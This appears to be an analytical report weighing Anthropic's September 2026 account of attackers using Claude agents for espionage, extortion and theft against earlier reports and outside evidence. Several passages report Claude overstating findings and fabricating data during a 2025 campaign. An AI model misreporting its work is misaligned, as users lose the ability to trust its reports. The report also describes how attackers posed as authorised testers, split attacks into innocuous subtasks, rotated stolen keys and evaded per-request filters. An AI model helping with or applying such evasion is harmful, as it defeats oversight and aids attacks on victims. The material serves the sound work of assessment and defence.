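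Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates serious cases and tries to work out which accounts belong together. Suppose one account asks Claude for a web page that imitates Olena's ministry, and another asks for help sorting Ukrainian emails. Neither request is strong evidence alone, but if both accounts connect from the same rented server, an investigator has reason to look at them together.

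For example, Anthropic found that GTG-50020 attacked about thirty AI companies from the same servers it had used against the AI vendor. In an influence operation, investigators used shared hosting to trace roughly 70 apparently independent news sites to one account. Guru and colleagues also combined each actor's activity across the Claude chat service, Claude Code and the API when they scored its risk, so an attacker couldn't look less dangerous by splitting the work across them.

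### What changed after the study of banned accounts

After Guru and colleagues studied the 832 banned accounts, Anthropic updated its classifiers and expanded its probes to look for the techniques most common among high-risk actors. In June 2026 it was also developing ways to recognise agents that carry out many steps on their own or decide where to go next inside a network.

Sequences matter because the individual steps can look ordinary. An agent inside Marlow Tiles' systems might list the databases, count the rows in a customer table and copy the table to online storage, any of which Marlow's own administrator might do on a normal day. A filter that checks each request separately could allow all three, but one that checks the whole session might detect that the agent began with a key it had found in a phone app.

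Anthropic also introduced real-time blocking on its most capable models for prohibited work such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Blocking can prevent Claude from answering an attacker's first request, while a ban stops only later ones. Guru and colleagues don't list the models with this protection, so it isn't clear how many of the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in the September cases had it.

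Blocking can also hinder defenders, who need to study malware and test their own networks. Anthropic sends their riskier requests through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets defensive security staff keep using its models for this work. But verification also makes an account more valuable to a thief, and some of the groups in the September report were already trying to get into trusted-access programmes.

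Anthropic doesn't say whether any of these changes helped it catch the attackers described in its September report. At least one of the operations, the hotel attacks, was still under way at the end of July, after Guru and colleagues published their study on 3 June.

### A timeline of the Russian-linked case

If GTG-20006 is the group Microsoft calls Storm-2945, outside sources give dates for much of its activity. ThaiCERT's public warning, *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026), dates the start of the hotel attacks to June, but Microsoft (2026) observed them from early May.

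| Date in 2026 | Event |
| :- | :- |
| February | The group begins phishing with the help of AI |
| Early February | Anthropic is deploying its new cyber probes |
| Early May | The hotel attacks begin |
| 14 May | Microsoft first sees one of the campaign's imitation Microsoft web addresses |
| 3 and 10 July | Microsoft first sees the copies of CornFlake and ChocoShell that it later lists |
| 23 July | ReliaQuest reports the hotel attacks |
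| 27 July | ThaiCERT issues its warning |
| 31 July | Microsoft publishes its findings, describes the intrusions as "ongoing", and thanks Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 10 September | Anthropic publishes its report |

The group therefore operated with AI assistance for between five and six months before Microsoft described it publicly. Hotel guests were at risk for about eleven weeks before ReliaQuest's report.

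These periods don't show how long the group had access to Claude. Microsoft doesn't say which AI model the group was using in February, and Anthropic doesn't give the date of any ban. Anthropic had helped Microsoft's investigation by 31 July, so it knew about at least some of the activity by then. Anthropic's report covers activity it disrupted up to August, so it presumably acted by the end of that month.

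If Anthropic banned the group's accounts in March, the spies started and ran the hotel campaign without them, and the ban achieved little. If it waited until late July, they may have had Claude's help for almost six months, including with the hotel campaign. Or Anthropic may have banned several accounts over that period while the group kept opening new ones.

Anthropic might have good reason to delay a ban. While an account stays open, investigators can learn which ministries the spies have entered and which servers they use, and a ban would alert the spies. But waiting lets the spies keep using Claude against their victims, so Anthropic would need to warn those victims or limit what the account could do.

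Anthropic published its account 41 days after Microsoft's. Some defenders already had their own information by then. ReversingLabs, a security company, had identified the group's malware weeks before Anthropic's report. Over 25 days, it received five versions of one small program used to fetch other malware. Anthropic may also have shared its findings privately before September.

### Why a ban may not end an operation

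When an attacker uses a stolen key, Anthropic has to separate the thief's requests from the owner's, then cancel the key without disrupting the owner's business for longer than necessary. The thief may also have other keys ready, and Anthropic found that the hacktivist's software switched between stolen keys automatically.

Suppose an attacker has ten stolen keys and uses one at a time. If each lasts three days before someone cancels it, the attacker can work for a month. If Anthropic and its customers cut that to one day, the same keys last ten days, and the attacker needs thirty keys to work for a month. Faster detection makes the campaign harder, but an attacker who can find or buy enough keys can still keep it going that long.

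Resellers add new stolen keys and session tokens as the old ones run out. They may also send many customers' requests through the same account, so a filter receives an attacker's requests mixed with those of programmers looking for a discount. If Anthropic bans that account, the attacker can go to another reseller.

Some schemes use a very large number of accounts. Reuters, in a story carried by ThePrint, reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic considered fraudulent produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. Banning a hundred accounts would have removed less than 3 per cent of them. Distillation campaigns like this one need an enormous number of answers, but a hacker can manage with far fewer accounts, which may be harder to notice.

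Attackers can also switch to another company's model, or to one with downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, so no AI company can withdraw access.

Attackers could probably adapt their saved skills and campaign notes to another agent, unless Anthropic or the authorities also took those files. This may make it easier to change models, though they might still get worse results from a weaker one.

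A ban also doesn't repair a victim's systems. Olena's ministry would still need to learn about the computer the spies had registered, so the intelligence Anthropic shares may matter more to the ministry than the ban. Anthropic mentions working with victims only in the ShinyHunters case, although it may have reached others through the authorities or Microsoft.

### Stricter safeguards on the most capable models

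Anthropic initially limited its Mythos model to about 200 organisations in Project Glasswing. When it released Claude Fable to the public in June 2026, it said the model kept Mythos' abilities but had stronger safeguards. According to SC Media, the safeguards block cyber tasks or send them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Sending a task to Opus prevents an attacker from using the strongest model on it, but the attacker may still get help from Opus. If Fable passes on a disguised request, Opus's own safeguards have to stop it.

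On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company was pausing the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep pace with development.

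Amodei also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) explained that this would give researchers time to develop new protections, and that Amodei might extend the delay if he was unsatisfied with their progress by January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it wasn't a direct response to the attacks in the September report.

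The release pause applies only to new models, and the attackers carried out their operations with older ones. The pause also allows Anthropic to give new models to selected organisations, as it did with Mythos. Those organisations would then have the kind of access that GTG-50020 sought.

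## How does the report differ from Anthropic's earlier ones?

Anthropic published three earlier reports on people misusing Claude, in March, August and November 2025. Claude helped hackers write tools in the first report and carried out most of a spying campaign in the third. The September 2026 report covers more groups and gives more technical detail. But Anthropic has changed how it looks for and chooses cases, so the reports are a poor guide to how quickly such attacks are spreading.

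### March 2025

Anthropic published *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* on 23 April 2025, though its title gives the month as March. Its main case was a commercial influence operation with more than a hundred social media accounts, and only two of its cases involved hacking.

One user was a skilled developer who collected leaked passwords for security cameras and wanted to break into the cameras. Claude helped the developer rewrite a data-collection tool, gather target web addresses and process posts from Telegram groups that share stolen passwords. The other user was a novice with little coding ability who wanted to make malware. The novice started with a simple script generator and, with Claude's help, built a graphical program that made malicious files security products would miss.

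Anthropic banned both but couldn't confirm that either had used the tools against anyone. It gave no number of targets.

### August 2025

Four months later, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a case in which Claude worked inside victims' networks. A criminal, GTG-2002, used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations in about a month, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote access systems for weaknesses, collected credentials and sorted the stolen data. It also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

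It isn't clear how many of the 17 organisations the criminal broke into. The full report describes them as "potentially" affected, while in a shorter summary Anthropic (2025) calls them targets. But the criminal took data from a defence contractor, a financial institution and more than one healthcare provider, so there were at least four victims.

The August report has four other hacking cases:

- GTG-5004, a developer in the UK, sold ransomware to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thought the developer couldn't have made the encryption work without Claude. It reported no victims.
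- A suspected Chinese group used Claude for nine months against Vietnam. It appears to have broken into major telecoms providers, government databases and systems for managing agriculture. Claude gave advice, wrote code and analysed what the group found.
- A Russian-speaking developer knew Windows well but relied on Claude to write malware. Copies appeared on VirusTotal, a site that checks files for malware, within two hours of Claude writing the code. Anthropic didn't confirm any victims.
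- North Korean hackers opened four accounts in October 2024. Automated checks banned two before the hackers had typed a single prompt, and the hackers abandoned the others. Claude therefore did nothing for them.

The same report covers North Koreans who used Claude to get remote jobs at large American companies and then to do the work. They invented work histories, prepared for interviews and asked Claude to explain office small talk. About 80 per cent of their use of Claude appeared to come from people who already had jobs. This was employment fraud to raise money for the North Korean government, and Anthropic didn't report that these workers hacked their employers.

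### November 2025

The November report covers a single campaign by GTG-1002, the group that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent and banning accounts. The group had attacked about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

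The operators built a framework that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to subagents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected credentials, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

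People chose the targets. They also had to approve the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign.

Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to five, the group got into 10 to 17 per cent of its targets. The hacktivist in the September 2026 report got into at least a third, but that doesn't show that attackers had improved, because a small political party's website is probably much easier to break into than a large technology company.

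#### Where the 80 to 90 per cent came from

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in the November campaign. It based this estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but didn't publish a count of the steps or a formula.

At its busiest, the framework sent thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day. Even the lower speed is good evidence that nobody was approving each command, because a person can't read and answer several a second. But we can't work out from it whether the AI did 80 or 95 per cent of the work.

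The full report also gives two examples with times. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and the operator needed five to twenty minutes. In the first example, the operator's share of the working time was somewhere between these two extremes:

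2 / (2 + 240) ≈ 1%

10 / (10 + 60) ≈ 14%

The second example gives almost the same range, so Claude did about 86 to 99 per cent of the work in these examples, measured by time. That is mostly above Anthropic's estimate of 80 to 90 per cent for the whole campaign, which may include tasks that took people longer. Anthropic's figure is best read as a rough estimate of the labour the operators saved. It shows little about how much control they gave up, since the attack couldn't go ahead without their approval.

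Anthropic gives no such percentage for any group in the September 2026 report. Its closest statement is that agents did "nearly all" of the work in one affiliate's theft from a software supplier. Readers therefore can't use the two reports to measure a change in AI's share of the work.

#### Claude's mistakes

Claude made mistakes that got in the attackers' way. Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" during the November campaign. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic's shorter announcement mentioned only occasional errors.

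Anthropic reports no comparable errors in the September 2026 cyber cases. But several of the attackers checked their agents' work, which suggests the agents were not always right.

Newer models may well make fewer mistakes. Better checking could also make mistakes matter less, because an agent that immediately tests a false password loses only a few seconds. Anthropic hasn't published an error rate for either year, so we can't tell how much of an obstacle mistakes still are.

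### The four reports side by side

The table counts only hacking cases. For August, it includes the North Koreans whom Anthropic blocked but leaves out the job fraud and four cases of other kinds of fraud.

| | March 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 | September 2026 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Cyber cases | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Actors | A skilled developer and a novice | Criminals, malware developers, and suspected Chinese and North Korean groups | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Suspected Russian state spies, a Chinese-speaking espionage group, criminals and a hacktivist |
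| Most autonomous use | Claude helped to write tools | Claude Code ran commands in victims' networks and helped to plan the extortion | Subagents did most of the tactical work, with human approval at key points | Agents attacked several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision |
| Stages covered | Preparation | Reconnaissance to ransom note | Reconnaissance to data theft | Reconnaissance to data theft, lasting access and resale |
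| Technical indicators published | None | Very few | None | For five of the six groups |

The September report is a clear improvement in its technical indicators, such as internet addresses, which it publishes for every group except the Changsha group. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025) noted that the August report had none. The August report did contain the ransomware seller's web and email addresses, but these would help the police more than a company checking its network. In November, critics complained that Anthropic had given defenders too little to work with, The Stack reported. Martin contrasts the September report's indicators with OpenAI's reporting.

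Anthropic has become less open about how attackers persuade Claude to help. In August 2025, it published a mock-up of GTG-2002's instruction file, in which the criminal claimed to be an authorised security tester. That November, it described a similar story that GTG-1002 told. The text of the September 2026 cyber cases contains little about how the attackers got past Claude's refusals. Those details would help show whether the old tricks still work.

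Anthropic also described its choice of cases differently. In the March 2025 report, it called them "representative of broader patterns" across its monitoring systems. In 2026, it said it chose the most notable and novel ones. A novice's malware might have been too ordinary for the September report, even if hundreds of novices were still making it. Part of the apparent progress from that malware to the Changsha group's exploit foundry could therefore come from a change in which cases Anthropic published.

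### What is new in 2026

The clearest change is the wider range of people using agents to run attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic described one such campaign, by a well-resourced state-sponsored group. In September 2026, it described similar work by suspected state spies, several kinds of criminals and one hacktivist.

Lone criminals had started earlier than this comparison suggests. GTG-2002 was already using Claude Code against many organisations in summer 2025, before Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign. Anthropic's account of how much that criminal left to Claude also changed. In August, it stressed that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions". In November, it wrote that people had been "very much in the loop" in the same operation. Both statements can be true, because how autonomous an operation seems depends heavily on what it is compared with.

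The automatic rebuilding of malware by GTG-20006, the Russian-linked group, also has a precedent. GTG-2002 had Claude Code disguise a network tunnelling tool so that Windows Defender, Microsoft's security product, wouldn't recognise it. When the first attempts failed, Claude suggested other methods. GTG-20006's agents tried again without anyone asking them to, which is new in 2026.

The attacks on AI companies have no close precedent in the 2025 reports, where none of the hacking cases involved stolen AI keys or an attempt to reach an unreleased model. The Changsha group's search for zero-days in security products also differs from the earlier cases. GTG-1002 had Claude write exploits too, but Anthropic found that the group relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools and did little advanced exploit development.

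Some other methods that look new have earlier counterparts. The Changsha group's campaign memory resembles the notes that GTG-1002's framework kept on credentials, systems and progress, which let operators resume an interrupted attack or hand it to another team. The skills that the Russian-linked spies wrote did much the same job as GTG-2002's instruction file from a year earlier.

### Has the method "proliferated"?

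In November 2025, Anthropic predicted that GTG-1002's techniques would spread. Ten months later, it wrote that this way of working "has now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated".

The claim about "every class" is fairly easy to satisfy, because the classes are state-linked groups, criminals and political activists, and a single hacktivist is enough to include the last. The individual groups fit less neatly. The Changsha group, GTG-50020 and the hacktivist all divided their attacks among subagents, much as GTG-1002 did. The extortionists' work looks more like GTG-2002's vibe hacking. The fake reseller, GTG-50021, doesn't fit at all, because it used Claude mainly as a lure.

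Anthropic also mentions "GTG-10002, as previously reported", which had its own attack framework. This is almost certainly GTG-1002 written with an extra digit, like the other labels in the September report, so it shouldn't count as another case.

Anthropic found no connection between the September cases, although "proliferated" could also suggest that criminals copied the Chinese group. The attackers more likely got the method from public frameworks, or from Claude Code, which offers subagents to every user. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also had reports of attacks with such frameworks. These reports support the claim of proliferation better than another case from Anthropic would, because they don't depend on what Anthropic looks for.

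There is good evidence, then, that different kinds of attacker now work this way. How much more common it has become is another matter. Anthropic kept improving its detection between the reports:

- In early 2025, its investigators used Clio, a tool that finds patterns in large numbers of conversations while protecting users' privacy.
- They found both GTG-2002 and the group that attacked Vietnam through what Anthropic calls "ad hoc threat hunting". Afterwards, the company began developing a classifier for extortion like GTG-2002's and added ways to detect malware development.
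- After the November campaign, it improved its cyber classifiers and began work on early detection of autonomous attacks.

Better detection alone can increase the number of cases Anthropic finds. Suppose 100 attackers run teams of agents in each of two years. If Anthropic catches 5 per cent of them in the first year and 20 per cent in the second, the number of cases rises from 5 to 20 even though the number of attackers hasn't changed.

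Anthropic's totals for banned accounts don't settle the question either. Anthropic (2025) counted 690,000 bans in the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) counted 1.45 million in the second half. In July, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months.

These bans cover every kind of violation, and Anthropic doesn't say how many involved hacking. Its rules for bans may also have changed. The 2025 page mentions only breaches of the company's usage policy, while the later ones add breaches of its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves. The share of successful appeals rose from about 3 per cent in late 2025 to about 11 per cent in early 2026, so some of the increase in bans may have come from mistakes.

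The study of 832 banned accounts comes closest to measuring change over time, but Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk they found. A fairer test would run the same classifier on random samples of traffic from both years and compare the share of sessions in which agents carried out an attack. Only Anthropic could run this test, and it would need to have kept enough of the older traffic.

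## How well is the report supported by outside evidence?

Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs, but they can compare its account with what other investigators found on victims' computers, on attackers' servers and in the traffic of other AI models. Support varies even within a single case. For example, Microsoft saw the Russian-linked spies hijack hotel Wi-Fi, but only Anthropic has described their theft of identity records in North Africa.

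### Which claims have outside support?

In the table below, "observed" means another organisation saw the same activity first-hand. "Consistent" means others saw different attackers do the same kind of thing, which makes Anthropic's claim more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

| Claim | Support | Outside evidence |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The Russian-linked spies hijacked hotel Wi-Fi and phished for device codes | Observed | Microsoft, Capraro and colleagues, ThaiCERT |
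| The same spies relied heavily on AI | Observed in part | Microsoft, which worked with Anthropic |
| A hacktivist built a searchable database of people tied to the French far right | Observed in part | French press reports |
| Attackers with agents can carry out a large theft within hours | Consistent | A six-hour case that Google investigated |
| Many kinds of attacker run public agent frameworks | Consistent | Britain's NCSC and Google |
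| Attackers use AI to find flaws and write exploits | Consistent | Google |
| Criminals steal and resell access to AI | Consistent | Okta, Unit 42, Google and METR |
| The spies' agents rebuilt detected malware until it passed | Anthropic alone | Microsoft saw rapid changes but not what caused them |
| Agents did nearly all the work in a ShinyHunters affiliate's theft | Anthropic alone | None |
| The Changsha group found zero-days in a major security product | Anthropic alone | None |
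| GTG-50020 attacked about thirty AI companies and wanted an unreleased Claude | Anthropic alone | METR had a similar incident, which nobody has linked to the group |

The hotel campaign has by far the best outside support. Capraro and colleagues described it seven weeks before Anthropic did and suspected a different Russian agency, so they weren't repeating Anthropic's findings. Their evidence and Microsoft's cover the hijacked networks, the fake pages and the malware, but neither shows what Claude did. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI, which is the closest thing to outside evidence that the spies used Claude at all.

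The hacktivist's case has some outside support. Paquette mentioned a Chinese AI and a possible team, and neither detail comes from Anthropic, so the French press apparently had another source. The hacktivist also put the database on the dark web, where other people could look at it. But the count of 14 break-ins among 42 targets and the account of how Claude helped come from Anthropic.

The many news stories about the September report add little support. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) repeated Anthropic's finding that people often oversaw the operations instead of carrying them out themselves. Otto and Martin also mostly summarised the report. If Anthropic made a mistake, all three stories probably contain it.

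### Google's report of 8 September

Google Threat Intelligence Group published a report on attackers' use of AI two days before Anthropic's. Google has more ways to observe attacks than Anthropic does. According to CyberInsider, the report draws on Google's tracking of attackers, break-ins investigated by its incident response company Mandiant, and activity its platforms detected, including misuse of its AI model Gemini.

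The main case is a credential theft that Mandiant investigated. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions for agents. The agents scanned for weaknesses, collected credentials, fixed errors and changed internet addresses without an operator. They worked from the victim's cloud, so their traffic seemed to come from a legitimate company. The attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in under six hours and stole thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations.

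Mandiant's findings are the best outside match for Anthropic's account of the extortion groups, who also collected credentials on a large scale and completed some thefts within hours. Mandiant drew on evidence from the victim's side, while Anthropic relied largely on evidence from the model's side. According to CyberInsider, Google considered the speed and independence of the work significant, but not the hacking techniques, which already existed. Anthropic drew the same distinction.

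SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* names TeamPCP, a criminal group that Google also calls UNC6780, as the attacker in this case. SiliconANGLE and CyberInsider mention only a financially motivated attacker. None of the three identifies the chatbot.

Google also found an exposed server running an agent platform called Recon, which had organised and tested more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for AI services. The operation resembles frkoo's search of Android apps, and frkoo also left a server exposed, but CyberInsider doesn't report any connection between Recon and frkoo.

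#### Spies who still used AI as an assistant

Several state-linked groups in Google's report used AI in much simpler ways. SecurityWeek reports that APT42, an Iranian group, used AI tools including Gemini to research targets, find their email addresses and translate messages. A Chinese group that Google calls Basin Castle asked AI models to profile important targets, write disguised malware and help when commands failed. These groups are well resourced, but their use of AI looks more like the engineering help at the bottom of Anthropic's range of autonomy. The difference is a reminder that Anthropic picked its most notable cases.

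Another China-linked group used Gemini to design a framework that would scan networks and study the services on them by itself. The group never got beyond trying to build it, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

Anthropic's cases may also leave out some of the more careful attackers, who can run AI models without sending prompts to an AI company. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a China-linked group that spies on research organisations, of installing downloadable models inside cloud systems it had already breached. Those models would have run on the victim's computing resources.

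#### An apparent contradiction over autonomy

According to SiliconANGLE, Google had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. Two days later, Anthropic described GTG-50020's unsupervised attacks on live web applications.

According to CyberInsider, Google said it had not seen a system that both discovered zero-days and used them against real targets with no human involved. This narrower version of Google's statement removes most of the conflict, because Anthropic doesn't claim to have seen such a system either. GTG-50020's agents tested for familiar types of flaw, and the Changsha group confirmed its zero-days in a lab. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Google regarded the change as incremental.

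### Google's report of 16 November

Ten weeks later, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had crossed what it called a significant threshold. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that Google named exploit_agent. It combines several agents, some using leading commercial models and others using models on the attackers' own machines. It works in four steps:

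1. When a software maker releases a fix, the system compares the code before and after.
2. It works out from the change what the flaw was.
3. It writes an exploit for the flaw.
4. It runs the exploit without waiting for a person's approval.

Suppose the maker of the software that runs Marlow Tiles' online shop releases a fix, but Marlow's technician doesn't plan to install it until Friday. The fix gives the system the clue it needs to attack the shop before then. The system therefore doesn't need zero-days, so its task is easier than the Changsha group's.

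Google's analysts examined the system's code and a server where the attackers kept victims' data. The data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The analysts didn't name a group or a country, but they called the attackers Russian-speaking because the code contained comments in Russian. This is fairly weak evidence, since anyone can copy code or write comments in another language.

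#### How autonomous was it?

Otto reports that no human was in the loop at any stage of the intrusion. Mancini (2026) reports in The Hill that Google placed the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Both can be right if people set up the system and then left it alone. One of the system's files had instructions for the user on where to enter API keys, so a person must have been expected to do at least that.

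Google's analysts believe this was the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end. Anthropic had already described autonomous attacks in September, but it also wrote that people chose the targets and reviewed the results. The two companies may have seen similar behaviour but defined full automation differently.

Much of the activity that Google described still went badly for the attackers. The automated tools left conspicuous traces that investigators could follow. On 21 October, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language used for many websites, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. Otto doesn't report how many successful break-ins exploit_agent made.

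Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight per month in 2025. One would expect such a rise if attackers were running exploit foundries like the one in Changsha. But August is a single month, one attack may use several zero-days, and the count doesn't show how many of them AI discovered.

#### Google's assessments over the year

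Google's 2026 reports make a better series than Anthropic's, because they appeared every few months and draw on more than one kind of evidence.

| Report | Google's assessment |
| :- | :- |
| February | AI mostly helped human operators, and there was no evidence that attackers widely used agents |
| May | Criminals had a zero-day exploit that they had probably developed with AI |
| September | Agents ran a large credential theft, but Google had seen no fully autonomous zero-day attacks |
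| November | Attackers had automated the whole path from studying a fix to breaking in |

The series supports Anthropic's claim that AI is playing a more autonomous role in cyberattacks. It is weaker evidence of how common such attacks are, because Google may also have improved at finding them.

Google has its own interests, too. Its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) gives the warning but also promotes Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini. Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the security company ImmuniWeb, had already dismissed the February report as "poorly orchestrated PR", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Google competes with Anthropic and so has a reason not to flatter it, but Google has also invested in Anthropic, and both companies benefit if customers conclude that only AI can protect them from automated attacks.

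### Evidence from other organisations

Unit 42, which doesn't sell a general AI model, recovered the record of an attack on 7 May 2026 by an agent running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Unit 42 found that the agent had picked a known flaw, downloaded a public exploit and tried to use it. The investigators could recover no instructions from the operator beyond the first task, though others may have existed. Anthropic holds records of this kind but hasn't published them. The attack also shows that attackers could get this behaviour from a model other than Claude.

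OpenAI's 2026 reporting adds a little support. It found that attackers switch between AI models, as GTG-20006 and the hacktivist may both have done. OpenAI also published a technical report on a July incident in which its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Otto notes that the break-in didn't seem to be aimed at particular targets. The incident is evidence that an agent can break into a real company without a criminal guiding it, but it can't confirm what criminals did with Claude.

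Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, was more sceptical in February, concluding that 2025 "was not a breakout year for AI-driven cyber operations" and that most malware using AI was still at an early stage. Anthropic, by contrast, had presented the Chinese campaign of autumn 2025 as a fundamental shift. That campaign could have been as advanced as Anthropic claimed while most attackers were doing much less. Recorded Future also made this judgement before most of the period the September report covers.

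### The dispute over the November 2025 report

Many security specialists doubted that Claude had done as much in the Chinese campaign as Anthropic claimed. They also complained that they couldn't check Anthropic's account or use it.

The Stack quoted a consultant known as Kostas T., who summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value" because it gave defenders no indicators of compromise. An offensive security specialist called djnn wrote that it "smells like bullshit". Anthropic had supplied none of the details he said such reports normally contain, including the attackers' web addresses, fingerprints of their files, the dates of phishing emails and the names of their tools.

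Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without indicators, nobody outside Anthropic could look for the campaign on their own network.

Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, also questioned whether Claude could have worked as reliably as the report suggested. He thought Claude's false reports of success might explain why the attackers got into so few of their targets. Still, he found the basic claim unsurprising, because many steps of an intrusion resemble the programming that Claude Code does every day. He thought it foolish to assume that automated attacks would stay this weak.

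The security researcher known as The Grugq asked why Chinese hackers would need an American model if China was doing so well in AI. Later evidence partly answers this question. Some China-linked groups run downloadable models, others have used Gemini, and the Changsha group kept using Claude.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta released open models, so he had an interest in the argument too.

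A report from the previous month shows how hard it is to prove AI's role without the model's records. The security company Volexity had concluded with high confidence that a suspected Chinese group used language models. Without access to the records, it had to infer this from the pace and variety of the campaigns and from some nonsensical decisions, and it acknowledged that no single clue was conclusive. Anthropic had the records but, unlike Volexity, published no indicators, and a convincing account needs both.

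### What the September report supplies, and what it lacks

The September 2026 report answers several of djnn's complaints.

| What critics wanted | In the September 2026 report |
| :- | :- |
| Indicators of compromise | Yes, for five of the six groups |
| The attackers' tools | Many, including the names of malware and public frameworks, and a list of skills the attackers wrote |
| What they stole | Yes, often with amounts |
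| Who is at risk | Industries and regions, but hardly any names |
| Dates | Few for individual break-ins |
| How to recognise an AI agent on a network | Very little |

The indicators are the most important improvement because outsiders can use them to test Anthropic's claims about who attacked whom, though not its claims about how much of the work AI did. If Marlow Tiles finds one of GTG-50014's addresses in its records, it has evidence that those criminals contacted its systems, but it still can't tell whether Claude or a person sent the commands.

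A few pages of transcripts from the 34-hour theft would show which decisions the criminal made and whether the agents needed correcting. Anthropic has reasons to withhold them, since they might contain victims' data or teach other attackers. But it could let an outside examiner read them in private and publish only the conclusions.

Anthropic gives both the number of targets tried and the number breached only for the hacktivist, so failure rates for the other attackers are also missing. If an extortionist's agents got into 12 companies after trying 40, they succeeded 30 per cent of the time and most companies should be very worried, but if they tried 4,000, the rate is 0.3 per cent and the 12 victims probably had unusually poor security.

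Naming the victims would allow a more direct check, because an airline or software supplier could compare Anthropic's account with its own records and might say if the figures were wrong. But companies often don't want this publicity, and naming them without permission might make others less willing to cooperate.

The report also doesn't give overall figures for cyber misuse. Anthropic gave Verizon, the American telecoms company, some results from its study of 832 banned accounts for Verizon's annual report on data breaches. That brought the findings to more readers, but the data still came from Anthropic.

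Anthropic sets a higher standard in the part of the September report on influence operations. It promises there to explain how it found each operation and who else contributed, and it uses outside research to check what happened after the content left Claude. In the cyber cases, it cites outside findings only for the Russian-linked spies.

### Reactions to the September report

Martin reported in The Record that security experts had largely applauded the report, but he quotes only one outside expert, David Agranovich, so the article is limited evidence of what the profession thought. Neither Martin nor Otto quotes anyone who disputes the findings. Both wrote within about a day of publication, when few people could have checked the indicators.

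Agranovich complained about press coverage before warning that companies might stop sharing such findings. He expected some journalists to report that "Claude was used" for something bad without mentioning that the public knew only because Anthropic had investigated. Some headlines fit his prediction. Euronews reported that Anthropic's AI had been used to hack French far-right organisations, but Reuters reported in its headline that Anthropic had disrupted the campaigns. Agranovich has done this kind of work himself, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether companies deserve credit for it. But his argument doesn't depend on his neutrality, because a company that finds misuse and keeps quiet avoids the bad headline.

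### Does Anthropic benefit from the report?

Anthropic had reasons to want attention in September 2026. WDBO reported that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. Two days before the report came out, an Anthropic researcher announced his resignation, saying that the company and its competitors were developing AI irresponsibly. A detailed account of catching spies and criminals would help Anthropic answer that criticism.

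Some of the findings also suit Anthropic's business. The report accuses seven Chinese AI companies, all competitors, of copying Claude's abilities. It advises customers to buy AI access only through authorised channels. This is sound advice given GTG-50021's fake shop, but it also sends customers to Anthropic and its partners. The report's warning that risks will grow unless AI developers and defenders act supports the case for the sort of regulation LeCun accused Anthropic of seeking.

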